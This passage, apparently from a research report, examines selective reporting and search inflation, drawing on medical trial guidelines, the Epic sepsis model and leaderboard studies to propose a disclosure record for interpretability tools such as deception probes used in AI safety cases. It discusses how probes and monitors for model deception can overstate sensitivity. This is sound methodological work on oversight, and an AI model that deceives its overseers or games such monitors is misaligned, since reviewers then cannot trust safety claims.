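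COMPare can't show whether anyone switched outcomes deliberately or how often switching changed a trial's conclusion. Its five journals are also among the most prestigious in medicine, so other journals may do better or worse. Its figures are probably accurate, because the team put all its data online and annoyed editors and authors, who had good reason to look for mistakes, found only two errors among 756 discrepancies. The registries let anyone detect switching, but these journals mostly didn't check them.

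### Registered Reports

Psychology journals have tried deciding whether to publish a study before there are any results. For a Registered Report, researchers first submit their question, methods and planned analysis. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. They can still add exploratory analyses. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

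Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

Part of this gap may not come from selective reporting, because researchers were not assigned to a format at random and some may choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they doubt. But ordinary psychology papers would need extraordinarily good hypotheses and very large samples to find support for their hypotheses 96% of the time, so selective reporting probably accounts for much of the difference. The format also doesn't appear to attract worse research. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* reports that 353 researchers compared 29 Registered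 Reports with 57 similar ordinary papers on 19 criteria, and the ordinary papers did not do better on any of them.

Ordinary preregistration is weaker because researchers publish a dated plan, but no journal has promised to print the results. *Preregistration in practice* describes two comparisons that combined both kinds of advance plan. In the first, 64% of the preregistered studies had positive results, compared with 79% of the studies that were not preregistered. In the second, the figures were 48% and 66%. Researchers also often depart from their plans. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes an analysis of 92 preregistered studies that led to published papers, and only 15 of those studies had followed their plans completely.

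### Many analysts with one dataset

Researchers can also get different results from the same data without hiding anything. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records of football matches and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction, and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, a slight effect in the opposite direction, to 2.93.

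The teams had made different but mostly defensible choices, such as which statistical model to use and which other facts about the players to account for. The study can't show which team was right, and the spread might be smaller for a simpler question. But if a single team ran all 29 analyses and published one, a reader could miss how much the results varied. Mahale's thousands of circuits for one task are a computerised version of the same experiment.

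*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that an experimenter chooses a model, a prompt, sampling settings, a number of retries, a way to extract answers and a metric. With three reasonable options for each, there are 729 possible experiments. Someone who adjusts the settings until the results look sensible may try only a few of these, all in good faith, but will tend to stop at one that matches their expectations.

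### The best of n noisy scores

The simplest kind of hidden search is picking the candidate with the highest score. A candidate's score is its real quality plus some luck. The highest scorer is likely to have had good luck, so its score tends to overstate its quality. Choosing it can still be the right decision, but it is a mistake to report its score as if the maker had tested only one candidate.

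Suppose $n$ candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$. The winner's score then exceeds its real quality by $E_n s$ on average, where

$$E_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \; n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a single draw falls below $x$. The factor $n\,\varphi(x)$ accounts for any one of the $n$ candidates scoring $x$, and $\Phi(x)^{n-1}$ is the chance that all the others score less. For ten candidates, $E_n$ is about 1.54.

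Realistic values of $s$, based on Chanin's repeated runs on a single dictionary, are 0.009 for sparse probing with one latent and 0.021 for TPP with 50 latents.

| Equally good candidates | $E_n$ | Expected inflation, sparse probing | Expected inflation, TPP |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.005 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.014 | 0.032 |
| 60 | 2.32 | 0.021 | 0.049 |

With ten candidates, the best sparse probing score would be about 0.736, which is 2% above the dictionary's average of 0.722. That difference hardly matters unless someone is comparing similar dictionaries. The best TPP score would be about 0.126, a third above the average of 0.094. With sixty candidates, the best TPP score would be about 50% above the average.

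Small test sets have the same effect on probes. Suppose ten probes each have a true sensitivity of 57% and are tested on 37 deceptive runs, the number in AgentDecept's test of false claims. The standard deviation of each probe's measured sensitivity is about 8 percentage points, so the best of the ten would appear to catch about 70% of deceptive runs if their sampling errors were independent.

Real candidates usually differ in quality, which reduces the inflation. If their true scores also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation $\tau$, the part of the winner's lead that comes from luck is

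$$E_n\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}}.$$

When $\tau$ is three times $s$, ten candidates give an inflation of about $0.49s$ instead of $1.54s$. So the winner's high score is due more to real quality and less to luck when the dictionaries are very different than when they are near-copies. The maker can remove this inflation by rescoring the winner on fresh data with new seeds and publishing that score whatever it is.

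### Related candidates share their luck

Candidates scored on the same test also tend to get the same items wrong. If the noise in any two scores has correlation $\rho$, the expected inflation for equally good candidates falls to $E_n s\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With ten candidates and a correlation of 0.5, the expected inflation is $1.09s$.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, applied this idea to public rankings of language models. Their example was the 27 versions of Llama 4 that Meta privately tested on a voting-based leaderboard before releasing the best. 27 such versions need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how closely related they are.

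The correlation is hard to guess. For one family of models, Yang and Chen got 0.90 by pooling all the test questions but 0.46 for the average score that the leaderboard uses. The smaller of the two tests in that average contributed most of the noise. If a publisher reports only the number of candidates, a wide range of corrections is therefore possible. Publishing every candidate's answer to every test question would let readers calculate the correlation.

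Yang and Chen found that 391 of 394 claims on one leaderboard that a model beat the one just below it lacked statistical support, even before they considered hidden selection. Hidden selection can still matter where providers test many versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and found that privately testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also submitted several variants to the real site and found that this could give an advantage even when the underlying models were identical.

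### Evidence that the harm is sometimes small

The textbook rule is not to choose a model's settings on the same test set used for its final score. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much harm this does. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of settings, then picked one winner using the test set and another using separate validation data.

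The scores were inflated on every benchmark, but often only slightly. On the two image benchmarks, choosing settings on the test set gained nothing in 41% and 48% of runs, nearly always because both methods picked the same settings. On a paraphrase-recognition task, it gained nothing in only 13% of runs. In the main results, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs for 20 of 24 combinations of model design and benchmark. The ranking of the models barely changed as long as they were all tuned on the same data.

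This is good evidence against treating every search as a scandal, and it should make publishers less afraid to disclose one. It is less reassuring for a safety case, which often needs an absolute figure, such as the share of deceptive conversations that a probe misses. Selection on the test set can only raise a score, unlike random variation between runs, which can also lower it. This inflation largely cancels out in a ranking if all the competitors benefit equally, but it remains in an absolute figure.

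### Reporting performance by search budget

In machine learning, the best-known remedy comes from Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*. They propose reporting the score somebody should expect after trying $n$ settings, for every $n$ up to the number actually tried. This requires no extra training, because the maker already has the scores. If a random search gave $N$ different scores, sorted from lowest to highest as $v_1, \dots, v_N$, the estimate is

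$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^{n} - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^{n}\right].$$

The bracket is the chance that $v_i$ is the highest of $n$ scores drawn from the list. If four trials scored 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, the expected highest score is 0.713 after one trial, which is the average of the four, and 0.753 after two.

Which model scores higher can depend on how many hyperparameter settings are tried. On a task of rating the sentiment of film reviews, Dodge and colleagues found that logistic regression did better than a neural network with fewer than ten settings, while the network did better with more. In another case, they needed 55 trials and 18 days of GPU time before they could expect to match a score published without a report of the search behind it.

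Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, showed that the estimate is biased downward. The formula draws scores with replacement, so it can pick the same trial twice. In the example, averaging the better score over the six pairs of different trials gives 0.767 instead of 0.753. But having enough trials matters more than the choice of formula. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) found that the difference between the estimators was small compared with the sampling error, and introduced confidence bands to show that error.

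*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) used searches of 200 trials to compare algorithms that learn how to act. Most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the score kept rising throughout the search. Readers therefore need to know the number of trials even when the budget is large.

Researchers have adopted such reporting unevenly. When Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% gave at least some of the best settings but only 10% gave the number of search trials. Conferences in the field then made authors fill in a checklist based on the team's recommendations. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge analysed 10,405 responses from 2020 and 2021 in *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023). Reporting seemed to have improved since 2018, but fewer than half the submissions claimed to give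 the number of search trials, and reporting improved little over the year studied.

Authors seem to have been reluctant to report the budget curve itself. One conference asked for it or a similar measure, and a year later accepted any summary statistic, such as an average with error bars. The share of authors answering yes was 27.3 percentage points higher the second year, presumably because the request was easier to meet. All these answers are self-reported, and some are probably too generous. Papers whose authors answered yes to every item were accepted less often than the overall trend would predict. Magnusson and colleagues suspect this is because some authors ticked every box without reading the items.

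For a shared tool, the curve is most useful to people choosing a training method. Someone who downloads a finished probe doesn't need to repeat the search and mainly wants an uninflated score for that probe. A list of the candidates and their scores serves both groups, since anyone can calculate the curve from the results of a random search.

### Where the comparison with trials weakens

A trial can have a protocol because it tests a hypothesis stated in advance. Much interpretability research is exploratory. The maker of a dictionary doesn't know which latents will appear and may reasonably change direction after seeing them, so a protocol written beforehand would mostly fail to describe the work. Once the maker recommends a particular latent for detecting deception, however, that recommendation is a definite hypothesis. The maker can fix the texts, threshold and score before testing it,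 as Mahale did with the analysis plan for the circuit study.

A dated plan is less convincing when the experiment is quick to repeat. A drug trial can take years, so a registry entry from before it began is good evidence that the plan came first. But somebody testing a probe might run twenty versions of the test in an afternoon, register the one that worked, and run it again the next day. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes this problem in research that uses language models for analysis, and proposes committing to an analysis before the model that will run it exists. A maker of probes could likewise publish a training recipe and a test, then apply both to the next model on the day of its release. This would help people judge the recipe, but it wouldn't help a company that needs a probe for a model it already runs.

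Probes are also easy to retest. A reviewer with a copy of a probe can score it on new examples that played no part in the maker's search, whereas a doctor can't simply rerun an antidepressant trial. The maker's selection doesn't affect the new score, even if the reviewer never learns how many probes the maker tried. New examples are easy to collect for language identification or toxicity. For spontaneous deception they are scarce and the labels are disputed, so a reviewer may have to rely on the maker's own test, and then the number of probes tried matters a great deal.

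## What medical reporting guidelines ask for, and whether they work

Medical journals have spent thirty years trying to make research reports more complete, mainly through hundreds of reporting guidelines. The most relevant to shared interpretability tools are CONSORT for randomised trials, STARD for studies of how accurately a test detects a disease, and TRIPOD for models that diagnose or predict disease from patient data. STARD is probably the best match, because a deception probe is much more like a diagnostic test than a drug.

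### How experts write a guideline

Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, explain how they revised the oldest of the three. They listed possible changes to the 2010 version, using published criticisms of it and a database they built of evidence on how trials go wrong. Participants in a three-round survey then rated whether each item belonged in the guideline. The 317 who answered the first round included 198 statisticians, methodologists or epidemiologists and 17 patient representatives. Thirty experts discussed the results for two days. They held anonymous polls where they disagreed, but didn't fix a level of support that an item had to reach. A smaller group settled the wording. A companion document gives the reasons for each item, with evidence where possible and examples of good reporting.

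The companion document is probably the part most worth copying, because an author who knows why an item is there can judge how much detail it needs. The process is harder to copy because it took more than five years, from the start of the group's joint work in January 2020 to publication in April 2025. Google DeepMind released both generations of Gemma Scope within about two years, so a guideline for dictionaries that took five years could easily describe tools that nobody uses any more.

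### What the closest guidelines require

CONSORT 2025 has 30 items. Authors must define each planned outcome, including its measurement and time point, and give reasons for important changes made after the trial began. These requirements would cover the undeclared outcome switching found in leading journals. A flow diagram shows how many people entered each group, dropped out and were analysed. Authors must also report all harms in each group and explain how they looked for them. A new section on open science covers where readers can find the plan, data and code.

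*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) also lists 30 items. A study of a diagnostic test compares it with a reference standard, the best available way of establishing who has the disease. Authors have to describe both, and state whether they fixed the threshold for a positive result in advance or chose it after exploring the data. They must also state whether the people who read one result knew the other. Finally, they must report the full table of counts and explain how they handled missing and unclear results.

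*Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* (2021), the plan for an AI version of STARD called STARD-AI, says that much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms had appeared without any guidance specific to AI. The finished guideline was published in 2025 and has 40 items.

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) replaced the original TRIPOD's 22 items with 27 that apply to both traditional statistics and machine learning. Authors must provide enough of the model, such as a formula or code, for others to run it on new patients. TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 version for language models, addresses some further problems. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (2026) describes two that earlier AI guidelines don't fully cover: a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and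 it may have seen the test questions during training.

Many of these requirements have a fairly direct equivalent for a shared tool.

| Requirement | Main source | Equivalent for a shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of cases | CONSORT, STARD | Transcripts or latents at the start, those the maker discarded, and why |
| Threshold fixed in advance | STARD | Whether the maker set the probe's threshold before seeing the test scores |
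| Reference standard | STARD | Who or what decided that a transcript was deceptive |
| Missing data | All three | Transcripts that the judge couldn't label or a monitor refused to read |
| Changes to the plan | CONSORT | Metrics, layers or latents added after the first results |
| Harms | CONSORT | What else changes when somebody steers with a latent or deletes a circuit |
| External validation | TRIPOD+AI | Scores on models and texts that played no part in making the tool |

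A flow diagram would be easy to add and would help a lot. For example, Tian and colleagues excluded 79% of the latents they had sampled before measuring how many cases the remaining ones missed, and a diagram would make that exclusion hard to overlook.

CONSORT suits circuit studies better than STARD does, because patching and ablation are interventions. The values that replace an activation are roughly equivalent to the placebo. CONSORT requires enough detail about the comparison treatment for someone else to repeat it, and readers of a faithfulness score need the same detail about the replacement values.

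Dictionaries fit STARD worst, because STARD is for tests that look for a particular condition, and a dictionary has many thousands of latents and no particular target. But once somebody recommends one latent for detecting deception, that latent is a test, and nearly all of STARD applies to it.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported an AUROC of 0.63 on their own patients, although Epic had given hospitals figures of 0.76 to 0.83. Across several outside tests, the AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation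 of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests some reasons for the gap. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, and doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. The model could therefore score well partly by detecting the doctors' suspicions, much as a lie detector can score well by detecting an instruction to lie. Epic had also used outcome labels that didn't match a clinical definition of sepsis. TRIPOD requires authors to list the predictors and define the outcome, so a complete report would have given hospitals reason to doubt the model before they switched it on.

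Epic released a second version in 2022 that fixed both problems and let each hospital fine-tune the model on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 visits to four health systems. This time the results supported the company's figures, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had measured. The old model scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits. Epic's figures were still hard to obtain, though, and the researchers cite a video call with two people at the company as their source.

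Results varied a lot between sites despite the good AUROC. For each site, the researchers found the threshold at which the new model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

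A hospital in Michigan that used Emory's threshold would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and Emory would get more false alarms if it used Michigan's. Probes have the same problem when someone uses them in a new setting without changing the threshold.

The last row of the table is there because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a patient's blood count hasn't come back. Patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count therefore had no usable score, and the researchers excluded them. Anyone who wants to know how many of all sepsis cases the model catches should count them as missed. For Michigan, that gives

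$$0.60 \times (1 - 0.30) = 0.42,$$

or 42% instead of 60%. Readers can make this correction only because Wong and colleagues reported the exclusions, as TRIPOD+AI and STARD require.

The result also depends on what is counted. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When the researchers judged each score separately, sepsis followed within four hours for only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but a nurse who has to respond to the alarms will care more about the second.

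The case supports outside testing even more than it supports better reporting. Researchers exposed the first model's weakness by running it on their own patients. A better report would have made them suspicious sooner, but they would still have had to test the model to learn its AUROC at their hospital.

### Study designs that flatter a test

The sepsis study included nearly every adult who arrived. Many studies of tests instead recruit one group known to have a disease and another known not to have it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that this design tends to compare "the sickest of the sick" with the "healthiest of the healthy". Severe cases are easy to detect, so the study overestimates sensitivity. Healthy people rarely have anything that resembles the disease, so it also underestimates the false-positive rate.

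In 1999, Lijmer and colleagues estimated the size of this effect and found that such designs overstated performance about threefold. Their measure was the diagnostic odds ratio. With $s$ for sensitivity and $f$ for the false-positive rate, it is

$$\text{DOR} = \frac{s/(1-s)}{f/(1-f)}.$$

A threefold drop in the ratio sounds worse than it is. The hypothetical deception probe from earlier, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%, has a ratio of 4 × 49 = 196. A third of that is about 65. If the false-positive rate stays at 2%, a ratio of 65 means a sensitivity of 57%. The probe would still be useful, but it would miss 43% of cases, more than twice the 20% its maker reported.

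The threefold figure is uncertain. A larger collection of 487 test evaluations gave a factor of 4.9, but only five of them compared severe cases with healthy people, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37. The same collection gave more certain estimates for milder faults. Studies that used existing records had ratios about 1.6 times as high as studies that planned their data collection, and studies that didn't take patients consecutively had ratios 1.5 times as high. One shortcut made tests look worse, since studies that selected patients because a doctor had already referred them for the test had ratios about half as high.

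Tests of deception probes often use the design that Lijmer and colleagues warned about, comparing instructed lies with plain, truthful answers. The hard cases are in between, such as fiction, honest mistakes, jokes and tactful omissions. STARD requires authors to report how severe the disease was in the patients who had it and which other conditions the patients without it had. A probe's maker would similarly report how blatant the lies were and how many of the honest texts looked suspicious.

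Makers can avoid the problem without testing a probe on everything. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* shows that researchers can still choose cases and controls separately if they draw both from one well-defined group of patients with a suspected disease. For patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, the results, averaged over 100 simulated samples, were similar to those for the full group. The maker of a probe could likewise run an agent on a fixed set of tasks, then test the probe on all the deceptive runs and a random sample of the honest ones. Somebody would still have to label every run first, which takes the most work when studying deception.

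Design faults remain common in published studies of diagnostic tests. *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases* (2024) found quality ratings for 308 studies of tests for blood clots, and only 120 of the studies were rated as having a low risk of bias throughout.

### Whether guidelines improve reports

Most of the evidence on guidelines comes from comparing journals that endorse one with journals that don't, or the same journals before and after endorsement. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises the largest collection, a Cochrane review of 50 such evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Trials in endorsing journals were reported more completely on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant at the strict level the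 reviewers had chosen.

Among individual items, the largest significant difference was in allocation concealment, which means preventing the people who enrol patients from knowing which treatment comes next. Trials in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe it adequately. But in a sample of 616 trials from 2006, only 25% reported how they had concealed the allocation. An 81% increase would raise this to 45%, so more than half of the reports would still leave it out.

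None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment. Journals that endorse CONSORT may have stricter editors or attract better-organised researchers, and reporting was probably improving anyway. Three of the review's five authors also led the development of CONSORT. This is a reason to want better tests, although it doesn't make their numbers wrong and they are frank about the weak evidence. There is less evidence for other guidelines. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* (2024) describes an early study in which reporting improved somewhat after STARD came out, mostly in journals that adopted it. It also describes a review of nine guidelines that reached no clear conclusion.

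Several teams have since run randomised trials at journals:

- Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, emailed peer reviewers a list of the ten most important and poorly reported items. They did this once for reports of trials and once for trial protocols.
- Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, gave authors at 46 journals a checklist customised to their type of trial.
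- Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, gave authors a document to write in, with the guideline's items already in place.
- Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, had someone who knew CONSORT well read each manuscript and send the authors specific requests for what was missing.

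The table gives the average share of the assessed items that papers reported adequately. The last difference allows for the manuscripts' scores before review.

| Intervention | Papers analysed | With it | Without it | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reminder to reviewers, trial reports | 243 | 69% | 67% | 2.7 (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Reminder to reviewers, protocols | 178 | 46% | 46% | 0.5 (−5.2 to 6.3) |
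| Customised checklist | 197 | 51% | 47% | 4 (−2 to 10) |
| Writing template | 37 | 57% | 50% | 7 (−5 to 18) |
| Expert reads the manuscript | 24 | 88% | 71% | 18 (4 to 32) |

Reminders and checklists may help a little, but the first three results make a gain of much more than ten points unlikely. The template trial is inconclusive because only 37 of its 130 participants submitted a manuscript. A similar writing aid did better in an earlier trial, but the participants were students who wrote parts of a paper in a supervised session.

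In the checklist trial, Hopewell and colleagues also had to exclude 39% of the manuscripts, mostly because these didn't report a randomised trial. In almost a quarter of the rest, the authors picked the wrong additions to the checklist or missed the right ones. A guideline for interpretability tools could cause the same confusion if it had separate versions for dictionaries, probes, circuits and their combinations.

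The biggest trial concerned ARRIVE, a guideline for animal research. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019, *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*) randomised 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE*. Authors in one group had to fill in a checklist showing where in the manuscript they had covered each item. No published paper in either group complied fully with the guideline. Full compliance was a harsh target, but compliance improved on only one of the 38 requirements, animal husbandry, where it rose from 52% to 74%. Nobody at the journal compared the checklists with the manuscripts.

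That is probably why the expert's reading worked when so many other measures failed. Authors received requests they couldn't satisfy by ticking a box, such as to name the exact method they used to generate the random sequence. The reading took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript. The evidence is still slight, because the trial had only 24 manuscripts from one journal, and the researchers had to estimate final scores for six that the journal rejected. But Hair and colleagues also mention ten *Nature* journals that made a checklist compulsory at the first revision, after which their reporting improved more than that of comparable journals. Enforcement seems to matter more than the checklist's form.

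### Endorsement, compliance and better research

A journal can endorse a guideline with one sentence in its instructions to authors, and following the guideline is often optional. *Family medicine journals' endorsement of reporting guidelines and clinical trial registration* (2024) found that six of 43 journals required authors to follow CONSORT. The *New England Journal of Medicine* told the COMPare team that it had never required this.

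Authors who use a guideline don't necessarily follow it either. *Adherence to PRISMA 2020 statement assessed through the expanded checklist* (Ivaldi, Burgos and colleagues, 2024) examined 222 systematic reviews published from 2022 onwards. Only 67 used the current version of PRISMA, the main guideline for such reviews, and none of the 222 followed it completely.

A completed checklist can also be wrong. In *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018) examined 12 trial papers from journals that publish authors' checklists. Six used the wrong version of the checklist. Of the other six, only one paper contained everything its checklist claimed. In one of the others, the authors ticked allocation concealment, but the paper said only that somebody picked a card blindly for each participant. The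 sample is too small for a reliable percentage, but it shows that editors can let such errors through, and the researchers suspect that a completed checklist falsely reassures them. Something similar may have happened at the language-processing conferences where some authors apparently ticked every box.

A study can comply fully with a reporting guideline and still be bad. For example, a trial that didn't conceal the allocation can comply with CONSORT by reporting that it didn't. Hopewell and colleagues warn in the 2025 statement against using the checklist to assess a trial's quality. They hope it will prompt researchers to plan better trials, which is plausible because researchers don't like reporting that they skipped steps. But the journal trials couldn't test that hope, because they measured what authors wrote about studies that were already finished.

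More complete reports would be valuable for a safety case even if the tools didn't improve. But the trials suggest that tool makers won't report a false-positive rate just because a template has a space for it.

### Formats from machine learning

Machine learning has its own documentation formats. The most common is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. It has sections for the model's intended use, training data, evaluation, ethical issues and limitations. They wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people and conditions, because an average can hide a group for which the model works badly. A probe's results could be split by language, user type or kind of deception.

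Anyone can publish a model card, and in most cases nobody checks it. Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face in 2024. Makers filled in the training section most consistently, while evaluation, limitations and environmental impact were among the sections they most often left out. Kroonen AI's card for its Qwen dictionary is fairly typical, because it describes the training in full but gives a single score.

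REFORMS (2024), by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, is closer to a medical guideline. Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning, with guidance for answering each one. Some of the questions concern leakage, where information from the test data gets into training and inflates the score. These questions would be useful for probes, because their makers often generate training and test transcripts from the same scenarios. But REFORMS is for papers that draw a scientific conclusion, and it is of little use to someone who downloads a tool and wants to know its limits.

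STREAM (2025), by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues, comes closest to a standard for safety claims. It covers AI companies' reports on their tests for dangerous chemical and biological abilities. STREAM asks companies to explain how a test relates to the threat, how they scored it, how hard they tried to get the model to perform well, and how people or other baselines performed. It also asks them to explain how the results support their conclusion about risk, which model cards usually leave to the reader. Because STREAM is about behavioural tests, it has no items for a latent's label or an ablation method. Its questions about effort matter especially for absence claims, because a weak attempt to find a dangerous ability and a weak probe for deception can both produce a reassuring result.

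Medical researchers have been slow to adopt the reporting guidelines for language models. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* (2026) reviewed eight studies, and only one mentioned TRIPOD-LLM. None gave its prompts in full, and three gave no information about them. Some of the eight may have been under way before the guideline appeared. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (2025) checked 23 studies in kidney medicine against TRIPOD-LLM and found much the same pattern as in the model cards. Most described their background and aims adequately, but they often left out details of the data and prompts, and seldom shared code.

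## A proposed disclosure record for dictionaries, probes and circuits

STARD, model cards and STREAM were not designed for a tool that one organisation publishes and another cites in a safety case. A disclosure record could fill that gap. The maker would publish this structured document with the tool, and users could attach it to their safety cases. The proposal is untested. The trials at medical journals suggest that makers will fill in the record badly if nobody checks it, so it should at least be short.

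To keep the record short, it should include an item only if a reviewer needs it to check some safety claim. This rule excludes a lot of what makers publish now. For instance, Kroonen AI's card lists the optimiser and the GPU, which helps anyone who wants to train a similar dictionary, but a reviewer can test the finished dictionary without knowing either.

The rule also excludes some evaluations that researchers recommend. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose evaluating every interpretability method on five dimensions: whether its importance scores match the measured effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour it accounts for, how stable its findings are, whether the components it identifies cause the behaviour, and whether people can use its explanations. The last calls for studies in which people predict the model's behaviour or fix its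 errors with and without an explanation. Such studies would be useful, but the record needs only a test of whether a latent's label is accurate, because a latent can detect deception reliably even if its label doesn't help anyone fix the model's errors.

Eight entries pass.

| Entry | A claim that nobody can check without it | Do published protocols ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model, site and version | The tool found nothing in the model that customers use | Yes |
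| Claims the tool is and isn't meant to support | The tool is good enough to rule out deception | Yes |
| Results with uncertainty, a null baseline and a simple baseline | The latent responds to deception, not just to certain words | Yes |
| Failures, with counts and denominators | The probe misses few lies | Mostly as examples |
| Search record | The probe's 80% sensitivity isn't the luckiest result of fifty | Rarely |
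| Assumptions, and what would refute them | This circuit is the reason the model refuses | Mainly for causal claims |
| Expiry conditions | The finding still holds after last month's update | For safety cases |
| Results for each test case, and code | The average also holds for customers who write in Spanish | Yes |

### What the tool is for and how long the record lasts

A model's name doesn't identify it well enough. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring a scope statement from any paper claiming that a frontier model is safe enough. It would have to identify what was tested: a training checkpoint, the launch version, a version with its refusals relaxed, or the system as customers get it. The maker of a tool also has to give the site, meaning the layer, the part of the layer and the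 tokens that the tool reads. Results may not carry over even between closely related models. For example, every probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained did far worse on the smallest model of its family.

The entry on intended claims can be very short. A maker might write that a dictionary is suitable for choosing which transcripts to read first, but not for showing that a model doesn't deceive, because nobody has measured how much deception the dictionary misses. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* similarly recommends that developers state whether a safety case is meant to justify a deployment, sketch a method or explore an idea. Vishwarupe and colleagues want authors to list every safety claim in a paper, with its scope and the material needed to evaluate it. A tool's maker can't list every claim that other people will make using the tool,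 but can probably guess the most tempting ones.

The reviewers of DeepMind's case also want developers to state how long a safety case should hold and which events end it, such as a model update, a jump in capability or a wider deployment. There is little evidence on how long an interpretability tool stays accurate. The makers of Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope both expect dictionaries to work on models that have had further training, but neither release gives the sensitivity of a deception latent before and after fine-tuning. Until somebody measures this, the cautious default is to suspend the published error rates after any change to the model's weights, and to renew them only by rerunning the tests on the new version with the same threshold. This may well be too strict for a light fine-tune. A maker who has shown that the error rates hold after several fine-tunes could reasonably set a looser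 condition.

The error rates should also be suspended when the setting changes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, warns that a monitoring result doesn't automatically transfer to a setting with different tools or incentives. If the maker publishes the test texts, they may end up in the next model's training data, so the record should give the date the texts became public.

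### Scores, failures and searches

Each main score needs an interval, the number of test cases, and the scores of a null baseline and a simple alternative. Lan and colleagues treat the null baseline as a minimum test, which an explanation fails if it still holds after randomising the labels or the model's weights. Barez and colleagues suggest comparing a method with random directions, single neurons, the directions along which activations vary most, and supervised probes where labels exist. For a safety claim, one simple baseline is probably enough if it is the method the user would otherwise choose. For a deception latent, that would be logistic regression, and for a probe, it would usually be a monitor that reads the text.

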